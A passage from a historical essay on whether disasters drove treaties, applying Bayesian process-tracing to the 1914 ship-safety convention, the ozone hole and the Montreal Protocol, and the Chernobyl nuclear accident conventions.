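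The two facts return the historian to even odds only because a single calculation treats them as evidence about the same question. The conference date is evidence about whether governments would have met without the sinking, and the new clause is evidence about whether the sinking changed what they wrote. If the historian takes the second question separately and starts again with even odds, the clause moves them to 3 to 1 that the sinking did change the content. The historian can then conclude that the conference was probably coming anyway and that the sinking probably made its rules stricter.

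The four tests can also take this form. An appendix to Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing* sorts them by what each kind of evidence can prove. (This is Andrew Bennett, the political scientist, not the philosopher of the forest fire.) The table gives invented probabilities of finding each kind of evidence, and shows how much finding it or not finding it multiplies the odds that the claim is true.

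| Test | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Evidence found | Evidence not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.50 | × 1.2 | × 0.8 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | × 1.9 | × 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.02 | × 15 | × 0.7 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | × 19 | × 0.05 |

With these numbers, failing a hoop test cuts the odds to a tenth of what they were, while passing it less than doubles them. The tests differ only in degree. If a historian thinks the missing evidence could easily have burned in a ministry fire, the 0.95 in the hoop row falls, and the test becomes a straw-in-the-wind test.

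Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, argue for using the probabilities directly. Fairfield's earlier study of taxing economic elites in unequal democracies had relied on the four tests, and they redid its analysis with Bayes's rule. They concede that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously, but they see the method as a way to train intuition and to find the exact point on which two scholars disagree.

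In the radio example, a critic and a defender of the disaster story might both accept that governments had set the conference date before the sinking. The critic thinks that conferences that need a disaster to succeed are seldom scheduled beforehand, and puts the probability at 0.3. The defender puts it at 0.8, because governments hold many regular conferences that achieve nothing. The fixed date therefore multiplies the odds on timing by 3 for the critic and by 1.1 for the defender. They can then count how often scheduled conferences fail instead of arguing about the *Titanic*. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, thinks that this logic helps even scholars who never use numbers.

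Historians can easily count one fact several times, so each new likelihood ratio has to take the earlier evidence as given. A government that has agreed to attend a conference will usually send proposals whether or not the conference is going to succeed. Once a historian has counted the conference date, the proposals may add almost nothing. If the historian treated a negotiating mandate, a conference date and a set of proposals as three independent pieces of evidence, each multiplying the odds by 3, even odds would become 27 to 1.

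### The convention of 1914

The case that the *Titanic* led to a new agreement is much stronger for the Safety of Life at Sea convention. Its conference opened in November 1913, 19 months after the sinking, and the usual account is that governments called it in response. When the ship sank, British rules from 1894 still set the number of lifeboats by tonnage, and their top category began at 10,000 tons, less than a quarter of the *Titanic*'s tonnage. The 1914 convention required a lifeboat place for everyone on board and provided for an ice patrol in the North Atlantic.

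An existence effect is therefore likely over two years. It is less likely over 20 years, because passenger ships were growing and there would have been other wrecks. If the *Empress of Ireland* had been the first wreck to shock governments into action, they would have had about two months to respond before the First World War began, so a plausible T0 is after 1918. Even careful reasoning about lifeboats in 1912 would not have produced that estimate, because it depends on a war that had nothing to do with ship safety.

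The war also kept the 1914 convention from coming into force. States adopted a replacement in 1929, which did come into force. The *Titanic*'s effect therefore looks smaller if historians date the agreement by entry into force rather than adoption. The 1914 text was still useful groundwork for the 1929 convention.

### Hindsight, memoirs and forgotten drafts

Hindsight can make a disaster look more important than it was. An ITU page on the history of its radio regulations credits the 1912 London conference, "after the Titanic disaster", with the article that gives distress calls priority and with establishing SOS. But Article 9 of the 1906 convention already required stations to give distress calls "absolute priority", and the 1906 regulations prescribed the signal. For the London conference, Britain proposed changing Article 9 only to make clear that stations did not have to answer calls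 they had not received.

Hindsight can also make a treaty look more inevitable than it was, because once it exists, every earlier memo on the subject looks like a step towards it. Historians can reduce both errors by relying on documents written before the disaster and by asking what a well-informed observer would have predicted the day before.

Memoirs also require caution, because negotiators have a reason to claim credit for the agreement. A diplomat who spent years on a draft may remember it as nearly finished before the disaster, while a minister who took charge afterward may remember that nothing had been done. Their letters and instructions from the time are better evidence. So is an admission that reduces the writer's own credit, such as the diplomat's concession that the talks had stalled.

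An earlier draft is weak evidence that an agreement would have come without the disaster, because officials, lawyers and campaigners have written drafts for almost every international problem. Suppose a historian would find a draft in 95% of cases where the agreement would have come anyway and in 80% of cases where it needed the disaster. Finding one then multiplies the odds that the disaster decided only the timing by just 1.2 or so.

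To know how strongly a draft predicts a treaty, researchers also have to count the drafts that never became treaties, such as the general convention against terrorism that UN members have discussed for decades without adopting. The political scientist Jasjeet Sekhon argues more generally that many case studies look for a cause that is always followed by its effect, when they should compare how often the effect occurs with and without the cause. His example is Theda Skocpol's claim that foreign threats help to bring about social revolutions, which Barbara Geddes challenged with evidence from further cases. Geddes's criticism succeeds if Skocpol meant that threats always lead to revolution, but the same data support Skocpol if she meant that threats make revolution more likely.

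A made-up example shows how this applies to treaties. In it, there are 70 drafts, each on a different problem. No disaster follows 60 of them, and 12 of those, or 20%, become treaties within 20 years. A disaster follows the other ten, and six of those become treaties in the same period. At the 20% rate, two of the ten would have become treaties anyway. Disasters would therefore account for about four of the six treaties over those 20 years, even though a historian could find an earlier draft behind every one. This estimate would be misleading if disasters tended to strike where governments were already working hardest on a problem. Researchers would then have to compare drafts that were at a similar stage and had similar support before the disaster.

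## Did the ozone hole produce the Montreal Protocol, or were the science, the talks and the substitutes already there?

The ozone hole was an alarming discovery, not a disaster with known victims. In May 1985, British scientists reported that spring ozone levels above Halley Bay, their Antarctic station, were about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, but the full sequence starts much earlier:

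- 1974: Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere.
- 1977–78: The US Congress added ozone protection to the Clean Air Act, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most spray cans. Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries introduced similar bans.
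- March 1985: Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which provided for research but limited no chemical.
- May 1985: The British scientists published their paper on the hole.
- December 1986: Formal talks on a protocol to limit CFCs began.
- September 1987: Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by 1999.
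- March 1988: The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, concluded that CFCs had caused the hole and that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere.
- June 1990: At a meeting in London, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

The British paper came out two months after governments adopted one ozone treaty and agreed to negotiate another, so some writers, including some on AI policy, credit the protocol to preparation. Others reply that less groundwork had been done than it seems, both in the talks and in the chemical industry.

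### What existed before May 1985

CFCs are cheap, stable chemicals that are neither flammable nor toxic. By the 1970s manufacturers were using them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. Molina and Rowland worked out that CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere. They drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

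UNEP, the UN's environment agency, took up ozone depletion in 1977. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1985) traces European involvement in the treaty talks to a decision of January 1982. The American government authorised its negotiators in November 1982. In March 1985, James Malone told Secretary of State George Shultz in *Action Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Oceans* that the text of the convention was essentially complete, but that the text of a protocol to reduce CFC emissions was "not yet satisfactory" after more than two years of negotiation.

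*The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) describes why negotiators had drafted most of a protocol by the time of the Vienna conference, but not its central article, on CFC controls. Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland formed the Toronto Group in 1983, and the United States joined later that year. The group wanted to restrict CFCs in spray cans. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity instead, which the group rejected because European producers had spare capacity and could have kept increasing output. In January 1985 the group offered a combination of the two, but the Community, Japan and the Soviet Union refused it.

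The convention also had opponents in Washington. In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs (Wallis)*, Wallis (1985) told Shultz that authorising the talks had been a mistake, because officials would use the convention as an umbrella for international regulation. He withdrew his objection on 21 March, and Shultz approved the signature the same day.

At Vienna, the United States also won support for a resolution asking UNEP to reopen the talks, with the aim of a binding protocol in 1987. This is the strongest evidence that the protocol was coming anyway, because governments set that date before the hole was publicly known, and they met it. But they had just failed to agree on controls, and the resolution did not specify any. It shows that governments would have met again without the hole, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have agreed.

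### Did the hole change the negotiators' minds?

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the ozone hole had little direct influence on the negotiations. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), he told a US Senate committee that most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly during the talks. The hole did not fit their models and might have had natural causes, and measurements over the middle latitudes had found no significant loss of ozone. He called the treaty preventive action, in contrast to earlier environmental agreements that responded to harm. Citing Benedick and the economist Scott Barrett, Militello also concludes that the British paper had negligible impact on the negotiations.

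Several others disagree. Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that although negotiators formally set the hole aside, it made them more willing to take precautions before the science was certain. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the article on controls for the United States, told ADST, which records the memories of American diplomats, that the hole was "one of the big events affecting the negotiations". The catalogue description of *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, a teaching case by Goodman and Bogart, credits the hole with prompting the Reagan administration to intensify its discussions with industry and foreign governments. A New Zealand newspaper report of August 1987, in Papers Past, attributed faster progress on the protocol to scientists' growing concern, particularly since the discovery of the hole. That report is useful because it appeared before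 the signing, so the treaty's later success could not have influenced it. But it gives the view from a country near Antarctica, and the main opponents of controls were in Europe.

Benedick and Litfin could both be right, since he describes what scientists accepted as evidence and she describes what made governments willing to act on weak evidence. An episode from January 1985 suggests how the hole might have made them willing. American delegates told the others about a Harvard University theory that the ozone layer could collapse once chlorine passed a certain level, and the European Community's negotiators called it alarmist. Four months later, the British scientists reported what looked like such a collapse. Benedick later explained that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without visible effect, and that ozone then fell steeply once the concentration passed two parts per billion. The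 hole must have made the idea of a sudden loss harder to dismiss, even though nobody had proved its cause.

If that explanation is correct, we would expect European officials to have mentioned the hole in writing when they changed position. Their instructions from 1986 and 1987 would be the best evidence in the dispute, because the European Community had been the main obstacle to an agreement.

Other changes between the failure of early 1985 and the success of 1987 could also explain the new positions. Worldwide use of CFCs was rising again after a pause. In 1986, a three-volume assessment of the ozone layer appeared, after more than a year's work by about 150 scientists. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gave a central role to authoritative assessments of this kind, and Militello finds that this one influenced American industry's position. NASA and its partners had launched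 the assessment in 1984, so it would have existed without the hole. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, takes another example from Benedick's memoir. Britain, the most prominent European opponent of controls, gave up the European Community's presidency during the talks in a rotation unrelated to the hole, and Belgium, Denmark and Germany then led for the Europeans.

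### What American officials wrote

Declassified American records allow a more direct test of the hole's influence on one important government. The State Department approved objectives for the talks on 28 November 1986. A May 1987 White House memo, released by the Reagan Library (2024), lists them, beginning with a freeze on emissions of the most damaging chemicals and scheduled long-term reductions. After the third negotiating session, in Geneva, Negroponte (1987) reported in *Ozone Protection Negotiations* that the countries were "within reach of agreement".

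By then the greater danger to the treaty was in Washington. State Department officials complained in May that other agencies, mainly the Interior Department and the White House science office, had started to question the science and the cost to American industry. In June the Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet committee responsible for the issue, took the dispute to President Reagan in a memo that listed ten decisions for him to make.

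The memo gave him several reasons to continue. Most scientists now believed, based on their models, that significant depletion was likely by 2040 unless governments acted. Analysts had found that the benefits of a freeze and a 20% cut exceeded the costs. If the talks failed, Congress and the courts might force the United States to cut CFCs alone, which would hurt American firms without protecting the ozone layer. The memo does not mention Antarctica or the hole.

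This omission is moderate evidence against the claim that the hole drove American policy. The council was divided over the reliability of the science, so its staff may have left out a finding that nobody could yet explain. Reagan could also have learned about the hole from a newspaper. Suppose a historian thinks the memo would have omitted the hole 40% of the time if the discovery had been decisive for Reagan, and 90% if it had not. The omission then multiplies the odds that the discovery was not decisive by 2.25. A better test would search all 28 ozone papers in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLI, Global Issues II*.

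The National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified documents, emphasises a different influence, cost-benefit analysis. In May 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had been sceptical of regulation, estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths and also appeared worthwhile. These estimates came from models of future depletion, so the economists did not need to know what had caused the hole.

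Only the State Department and the EPA wanted the further 30% cut to take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voted against it. On 18 June, Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not have the answers. Six days later he approved the automatic cut and every other position the two agencies shared. Nobody knows exactly why. Benedick credited Shultz, and others have pointed out that surgeons had twice removed skin cancers from Reagan. His choice helped determine whether the treaty would require a cut of 50% or closer to 20%.

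Later writers sometimes make the role of the hole look clearer than it was. In its introduction to the records, the National Security Archive credits the British paper of May 1985 with finding that CFCs were to blame. The British scientists suspected chlorine, but the proof came almost three years later. In June 1987, Reagan's advisers still disagreed about whether the evidence for ozone depletion was reliable.

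### The proof of March 1988

While negotiators argued in Montreal in September 1987, scientists were measuring gases over Antarctica with balloons, satellites and converted spy planes. About two weeks after the signing, they announced high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal loss of ozone yet recorded. In March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel reported ozone losses of 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology by the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

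These findings showed that the new treaty was too weak. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so halving emissions would still have let chlorine accumulate. Benedick explained that even holding chlorine steady, at about three parts per billion, would have made the hole permanent. To close it, governments had to bring chlorine back down to about two parts per billion, which meant eliminating the chemicals almost entirely.

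American officials' proposal of late 1986 included possible cuts of 20%, 50% and 90%, but a near-total phase-out did not win enough support. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that in September 1988 the head of the EPA, citing the panel, said for the first time that countries must go beyond the protocol. Governments adopted the complete phase-out in London less than two years later. Benedick, who had played down the hole's influence on the 1987 text, told American physicists in 2001 that governments moved rapidly to strengthen the treaty once scientists had proved what caused the hole.

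Governments had refused a measure, then accepted it after receiving new evidence that bore directly on it. This is much better evidence of an effect on the treaty's content than anything in the records of 1987. The groundwork also mattered, because the protocol already provided for regular reviews of the science, with the first due in 1990. Governments could therefore tighten an existing treaty without designing a new one.

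The panel delivered two shocks at once, one about the Antarctic hole and the other about ozone losses over the north. It found the northern losses partly by re-examining measurements from ground stations, and they would have occurred even without the hole. Evidence of thinning ozone above Europe and North America might have led to tighter limits by itself, but a 3% loss would have been less frightening than the collapse over Antarctica, and easier to treat as a reason for another moderate cut.

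### Were cheap substitutes ready?

Some economists give the ozone hole little importance and argue that governments agreed to the protocol because the cost was low. Barrett supplied the theory in 1994. He asked which environmental treaties countries would join and obey out of self-interest, since no world government can force them to.

In a simple version of his model, 20 identical countries share equally in the benefits of reducing pollution, but each pays for its own reductions. Each additional cut costs a country more than the one before and brings the world less benefit. Let r be the rate at which a country's cost per additional cut rises, divided by the rate at which the world's benefit per additional cut falls. The countries make 1/(1 + r) of the cuts that would bring any benefit if each acts alone, and 1/(1 + r/20) if they cooperate fully.

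| Cost ratio r | Cuts made if countries act alone | Cuts made with full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 10 | 9% | 67% |

Cooperation adds most in the last two rows, where costs are higher, but there each country is also tempted to let the others pay. Barrett found that large treaties can sustain themselves only when costs are low, as in the first row, where countries would take most of the same action without a treaty. If the Montreal Protocol was a treaty of this kind, neither the hole nor the protocol changed very much. Barrett later gave the protocol more credit, suggesting that its limits on trade with countries outside it had solved the enforcement problem.

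A popular version of the argument is that substitutes for CFCs already existed. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun to change to safe alternatives. The economist Geoffrey Heal and others have made a similar case. But a treaty can be worth its cost without ready substitutes. In the American analysis, the benefits were so large that controls would have been justified even at several times the expected cost.

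DuPont, the leading American producer, is central to this dispute. Several manufacturers looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped in about 1981. They expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no government seemed likely to require them. According to a second NJIT chronology, manufacturers said in June 1986 that safe substitutes might be possible at a high enough price. That September, an industry lobbying group accepted limits on the growth of CFC use, and DuPont announced it would call for limits on worldwide production.

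DuPont may have changed its position because it hoped to sell alternatives to CFCs. Reinstein recalled that the company was working on them while ICI, its British competitor, was behind, so the talks became partly a trade negotiation. Even without a new product, DuPont had a reason to prefer a treaty, which would restrict everyone. If Congress or the courts limited only American firms, European producers could take their customers. DuPont could also afford some loss, since CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

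DuPont's later behaviour is easier to explain as a response to the scientific proof than as a plan it had settled in 1986. In February 1988, three American senators asked the company to stop making CFCs, and in early March its chairman refused. Three weeks later, after the panel's findings had become public, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

### Patents before and after Montreal

Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics, tested the claim about substitutes by counting patents and scientific articles. She listed 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs, most of them from a 1988 report on how possible substitutes would behave in the atmosphere. She then searched for each molecule, under all its names, in American patents filed from 1976 onward and a large collection of scientific articles from 1970 onward. She found 3,270 patents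 and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the molecules.

There were few patents on the substitutes before 1987, and the number was not rising much, but afterwards it rose steeply. Patents for HFC-134a, a leading substitute in refrigeration, went from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990. Research might have grown across the whole chemical industry, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which had similar uses but no connection with ozone. From a larger list, she selected the 28 whose trends before 1987 were closest to those of the substitutes.

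Her main method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest:

effect = (substitutes after 1987 − substitutes before) − (pollutants after 1987 − pollutants before)

By this measure, each substitute gained about 21 more patents a year between 1988 and 1992, an increase of nearly 400% over the earlier average of 5.4. It also gained about 13 more articles a year between 1988 and 1995, over an earlier average of 2.2. Dugoua gives the increase in articles as 500% in her introduction and 576% in her results. The increase in patents became statistically significant in 1989, and the increase in articles in 1990.

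Because 40% of the patents mentioned more than one substitute and so were not independent observations, she also used a second method, which treated all 14 molecules as one and counted each document once. She compared the substitutes with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of pollutants whose counts had closely followed theirs until 1985. The substitutes gained about 84 patents and 49 articles a year over this mixture, or 135% and 177%. These smaller figures are safer to quote, because the first method would exaggerate the growth in inventions if patents after 1987 tended to list more substitutes each.

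These figures come from Dugoua's 2023 working paper. The version published under the same title in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* (Dugoua 2025) also concludes that the protocol increased research on alternatives and that substitutes were not readily available beforehand.

Dugoua found that monthly patent applications rose gradually, with no jump after the treaty was signed in September 1987. If firms had made the inventions earlier and kept them secret, they should have hurried to patent them before a competitor did, as soon as the treaty created a market. Of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before. But in the weeks after the signing, DuPont and Allied, another American producer, applied for patents that other inventors later cited often. These two firms probably had a head start on some technologies, though most of their patents came after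 1989.

Her results also fit what the industry knew. Chemists had known many of the possible substitutes for decades, and one, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production. They did not know whether the others were safe enough, how to make them cheaply in bulk, or how to adapt millions of machines to use them. Recycling and more careful use could achieve the first cuts. In 1987, American officials who favoured the treaty thought existing methods could deliver a 20% cut, and they wanted the further 30% because it would make firms develop substitutes.

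### What the patent counts leave open

Dugoua's study is good evidence against the claim that substitutes were ready, but weaker evidence that the treaty alone produced them. Her comparison measures the combined effect of everything that influenced CFC substitutes after 1987 but not the other pollutants, including, as she notes, the stricter agreements of 1990 and 1992 and the national laws that put them into effect.

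The Ozone Trends Panel reported six months after the signing, and the rise in patents became significant only in the following year, so yearly counts cannot separate the effect of the treaty from that of the scientific proof. To check whether public alarm could explain the rise, Dugoua looked at six substitutes with uses that consumers never see, such as cleaning precision parts. Patents for almost all of them also rose sharply, which makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation. But a manufacturer of industrial solvents could still have read the panel's report, concluded that governments would soon ban CFCs, and begun looking for substitutes.

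The low patent counts before 1987 don't show that the discovery had no effect on research, because patents take time to appear. Dugoua cites an earlier study of energy technology in which patents followed price changes by an average of 3.7 years. With a similar delay, research that firms began in response to the British paper of May 1985 would have produced patents in early 1989.

A last difficulty is that Dugoua compares the actual world with one in which, without a treaty, governments took only limited action of their own. She has some reason for this assumption, because the national bans of the 1970s covered uses for which cheap alternatives existed, and American industry had blocked a 1980 EPA proposal to freeze other uses. By 1987, however, the White House expected Congress or the courts to impose cuts if the talks failed. Cuts in so large a market would also have encouraged firms to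 look for substitutes, though perhaps fewer firms, and with less confidence that foreign competitors would face the same rules.

Dugoua's explanation of how the treaty grew stronger is still persuasive. Barrett's model treats the cost of reducing pollution as fixed, but if early cuts lead firms to find cheaper methods, a target that was out of reach in one negotiation can become acceptable in the next. In the table, lowering r from 1 to 0.1 raises the cuts that countries are willing to make alone from 50% to 91%. Reinstein, who took part in the 1990 negotiations, similarly said that the 1987 treaty had signalled to industry that it should get substitutes working, and that this had succeeded by the London meeting. The complete phase-out agreed in 1990 thus had at least two causes, the evidence that it was necessary and the growing belief that firms could manage it.

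### Existence, timing, content and participation

The smallest plausible change to history that would test whether the protocol depended on the hole is a later discovery. The hole could easily have been found later, because software on American and Japanese satellites had rejected the low readings as errors, and the British scientists hesitated to publish figures that seemed too fantastic. The British government also stopped paying for their research in 1985, and an American association of chemical manufacturers took over the funding because it wanted the uncertainty settled. If nobody had noticed the hole until 1988, governments would still have had the Vienna resolution, the scientific assessment, the American economic analysis and the threat of action by Congress. They would probably have agreed on a binding limit on CFCs within ten years, so the hole probably didn't determine whether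 a limit would exist by then.

The ozone hole may have affected the timing of the 1987 agreement, but probably not by much. The target date was set before the discovery, so the hole did not bring the protocol forward from a later planned date, but it may have prevented a delay. The previous round of talks had failed on the same issue, and without the hole the Europeans might have held out for another year or two. A reasonable range for T0, the date of agreement without the discovery, is September 1987 to about 1990.

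The hole had its largest effect on what governments agreed to, mostly after 1987. It may have made some governments more willing to accept a 50% cut, but the American records contain better explanations for that figure. Without proof that CFCs had caused the hole, governments would probably have adopted a weaker amendment in London in 1990 than the phase-out they agreed to. It is less likely that they would have gone 20 years without a phase-out, because losses over the northern hemisphere would have continued to grow. So if "the agreement" means the phase-out, the discovery and its explanation probably brought it forward by several years. This mattered because CFCs released in the meantime would have gone on destroying ozone for decades.

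There is little evidence that the ozone hole led more countries to join the agreements. It did not make governments hurry to ratify the treaty they already had. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) needed 20 ratifications and entered into force only in September 1988, three and a half years after its adoption. American diplomats did use the new findings to recruit members for the protocol. In October 1987, the State Department's *Cable State 319737 to All Diplomatic* asked embassies to urge every government to join before the end of 1988. In December, *Cable State 382907 to All Diplomatic* added that embassies should make sure governments knew about the Antarctic results. The high-income countries all ratified the protocol between April and December 1988. They may have been responding to the findings, but their negotiators had already accepted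 the protocol, and several had been campaigning for it since 1983.

The protocol's own terms explain later membership better. Countries that stayed out risked losing access to members' markets. Reinstein said this was a message to industrialising countries such as South Korea. Developing countries that joined had ten extra years to meet the limits, and from 1990 they could also get money from a fund to switch to substitutes.

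## Did Chernobyl create the nuclear accident conventions, or make existing guidelines binding?

Governments had already spent more than two years negotiating limits on CFCs when scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, but no global talks on a nuclear accident treaty were under way when a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. Governments adopted two such treaties exactly five months after the explosion. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to warn others when radioactive material from an accident may harm them. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets rules for requesting and giving help.

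The negotiators had voluntary guidelines on both subjects to work from, recently published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. So the accident may have created the conventions, or it may only have given legal force to existing rules.

Delegates at the session that adopted the conventions described the accident's role differently. According to the IAEA record, Hungary's delegate called it sad that governments had needed a major accident to reach even a preliminary consensus. Belgium's delegate, apparently speaking about safety cooperation more broadly, said that work had already begun and that Chernobyl had accelerated it, according to another IAEA record.

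### Guidelines instead of a treaty

The IAEA had planned for mutual help after radiation accidents since 1959, and in 1963 it signed an assistance agreement with Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Experts then wrote model agreements for other groups of countries, which the agency circulated in 1967 (Watanabe, *Multilateral conventions*, 1987). But in 1986 the Nordic agreement was still the agency's only one (IAEA Bulletin, 1986). Some European neighbours also promised to warn and help each other, as France and Switzerland did in 1979.

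In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the technical staff at the plant grew from ten to almost 2,000 within two weeks. Few countries could have found so many experts by themselves. Of the 56 countries that answered an IAEA questionnaire in 1982, 44 said they might need outside help after a major accident.

These figures come from *International Response To Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985), which the General Accounting Office (GAO), the US government's auditor, published seven months before Chernobyl. The report is also the best evidence of what governments would accept at the time. In 1981 the United States proposed a binding convention on emergency assistance. It wanted countries to settle in advance who would direct foreign helpers, who would pay for them, and whether anyone could sue them if their advice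 made things worse. Some European governments, which GAO did not name, doubted that a convention was needed. As a compromise, the IAEA's board of governors asked for an expert study. In June 1982, experts from 31 countries accepted the substance of the American proposals but recommended a non-binding circular, because a convention could take too long.

The agency then published two sets of guidelines: the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984, INFCIRC/310) and its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985, INFCIRC/321), on warning neighbours. Sources date them differently because the agency printed each set in the January after its experts had met. Szasz (1986), in *International Atomic Energy Agency*, dates them to 1983 and 1984, when the experts did the work.

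By 1985 the United States had stopped pressing for a convention. In a May 1985 letter, which GAO printed, the State Department said its efforts since 1981 had shown that other governments were not ready to negotiate one. Many thought a convention would intrude on domestic matters such as reactor safety regulation. GAO added that some countries worried about liability. The department saw "no prospect of an imminent change" and opposed a new attempt.

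Well-informed people made this forecast less than a year before the disaster, which makes it almost exactly the kind of evidence a historian would want. The guidelines pass the hoop test for a ripe agreement, since somebody was working on the problem, but the forecast is strong evidence that a treaty on assistance was not about to follow. However, officials who have failed to get a treaty may exaggerate how impossible it was, and the letter concerned only assistance. GAO describes no proposal for a global duty to warn other countries, and so no rejection of one. The State Department listed whether such a duty existed as an unresolved legal question, and the guidelines on warnings were for neighbouring countries that chose to make their own arrangements.

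### Five months in 1986

Soviet authorities announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after monitoring stations in Sweden detected the fallout. On 5 May, the leaders of seven large industrial democracies, meeting in Tokyo, called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. In a televised speech on 14 May, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international system of prompt warnings.

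A week later, the IAEA's board asked for experts to draft two agreements urgently, taking the guidelines into account. On 13 June the board also asked for a special session of the agency's General Conference, which includes all members, according to the IAEA's *Provisional Agenda* (1986). The experts therefore had a deadline before they began negotiating.

Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. That was about three times as many countries as had helped write either set of guidelines. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) contains the texts the experts agreed on and a record of their last meeting. Sweden's expert said the result was a greater success than anyone could have expected. Indonesia's expert found the speed remarkable because treaties normally take considerable time.

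On 26 September, 94 delegations adopted both conventions by consensus. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed them at once (Los Angeles Times, *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents*). The notification convention came into force a month later. It needed the consent of only three states, which it received on the first day (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). The assistance convention came into force in February 1987.

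### The texts compared

Much of the notification convention came from the guidelines. For example, the guidelines list seven kinds of information that a country should provide during an emergency, including the nature and time of the accident, the characteristics of the release, weather conditions and monitoring results. All seven have a counterpart in the convention. The most important provisions compare as follows.

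| Subject | Guidelines | 1986 conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Events to report | An actual or potential release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | An actual or likely release that has crossed or may cross a border and could be of such significance for another state |
| Who receives the warning | In practice, a neighbour whose territory falls within the plant's emergency planning zone | Every state that the accident affects or may affect physically, and the IAEA |
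| Use of the information | Recipients should keep it confidential | Recipients may use it freely unless the sender gave it in confidence |
| Control of foreign helpers | Overall control "should rest with the requesting State" | Overall control "shall be the responsibility" of the requesting state, unless the parties agree otherwise |
| Reply to a request for help | No state has to offer or provide help | A state must promptly decide whether it can help and tell the requesting state |

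The most obvious change is from "should" to "shall". When a reporter asked Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, what difference the notification agreement would have made in April, he answered that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". Sweden's expert likewise said that countries joining the convention would accept binding obligations of a kind that no earlier multilateral agreement had contained.

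The change in who must receive a warning was at least as important. The guidelines defined a reportable event broadly, but their practical rule applied when local authorities had been alerted and a plant's emergency planning zone, the surrounding area where officials prepare for measures such as evacuation, crossed a border. Chernobyl was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest Soviet border. Under that rule, the Soviet government would have had no reason to warn Sweden, where the fallout first came to light. The convention did more than make the guidelines binding, because it extended the warning to distant countries.

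The assistance convention stayed closer to the guidelines it was based on. It created a duty to answer requests for help but, like the guidelines, no duty to provide help. It also kept some of their non-binding wording, such as that the assisting country "should" designate a person to lead its team.

This comparison cannot show what the IAEA's staff contributed and what the governments did. The staff prepared a working draft of each agreement before the experts met, and the IAEA later printed both drafts in its Legal Series, alongside the guidelines and the final texts. The governments either had only to accept a wider duty to warn that was already in the staff's draft, or added it themselves in four weeks.

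### What governments left out

Experts from Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain wanted the duty to warn to cover every nuclear accident, including those involving weapons. The United States objected for national security reasons, and its expert said weapons did not pose a large enough hazard to justify detailed obligations. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report and no reason to object.

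Until the day before the experts finished, the American expert had instructions to oppose even implicit coverage of activities associated with nuclear weapons. Washington then accepted a new Article 3, under which countries "may" report accidents that the main duty does not cover. The five states with nuclear weapons separately promised to disclose weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. The conference's final document, IAEA (1986), noted several states' calls for early notification of all accidents, but such calls create no obligation.

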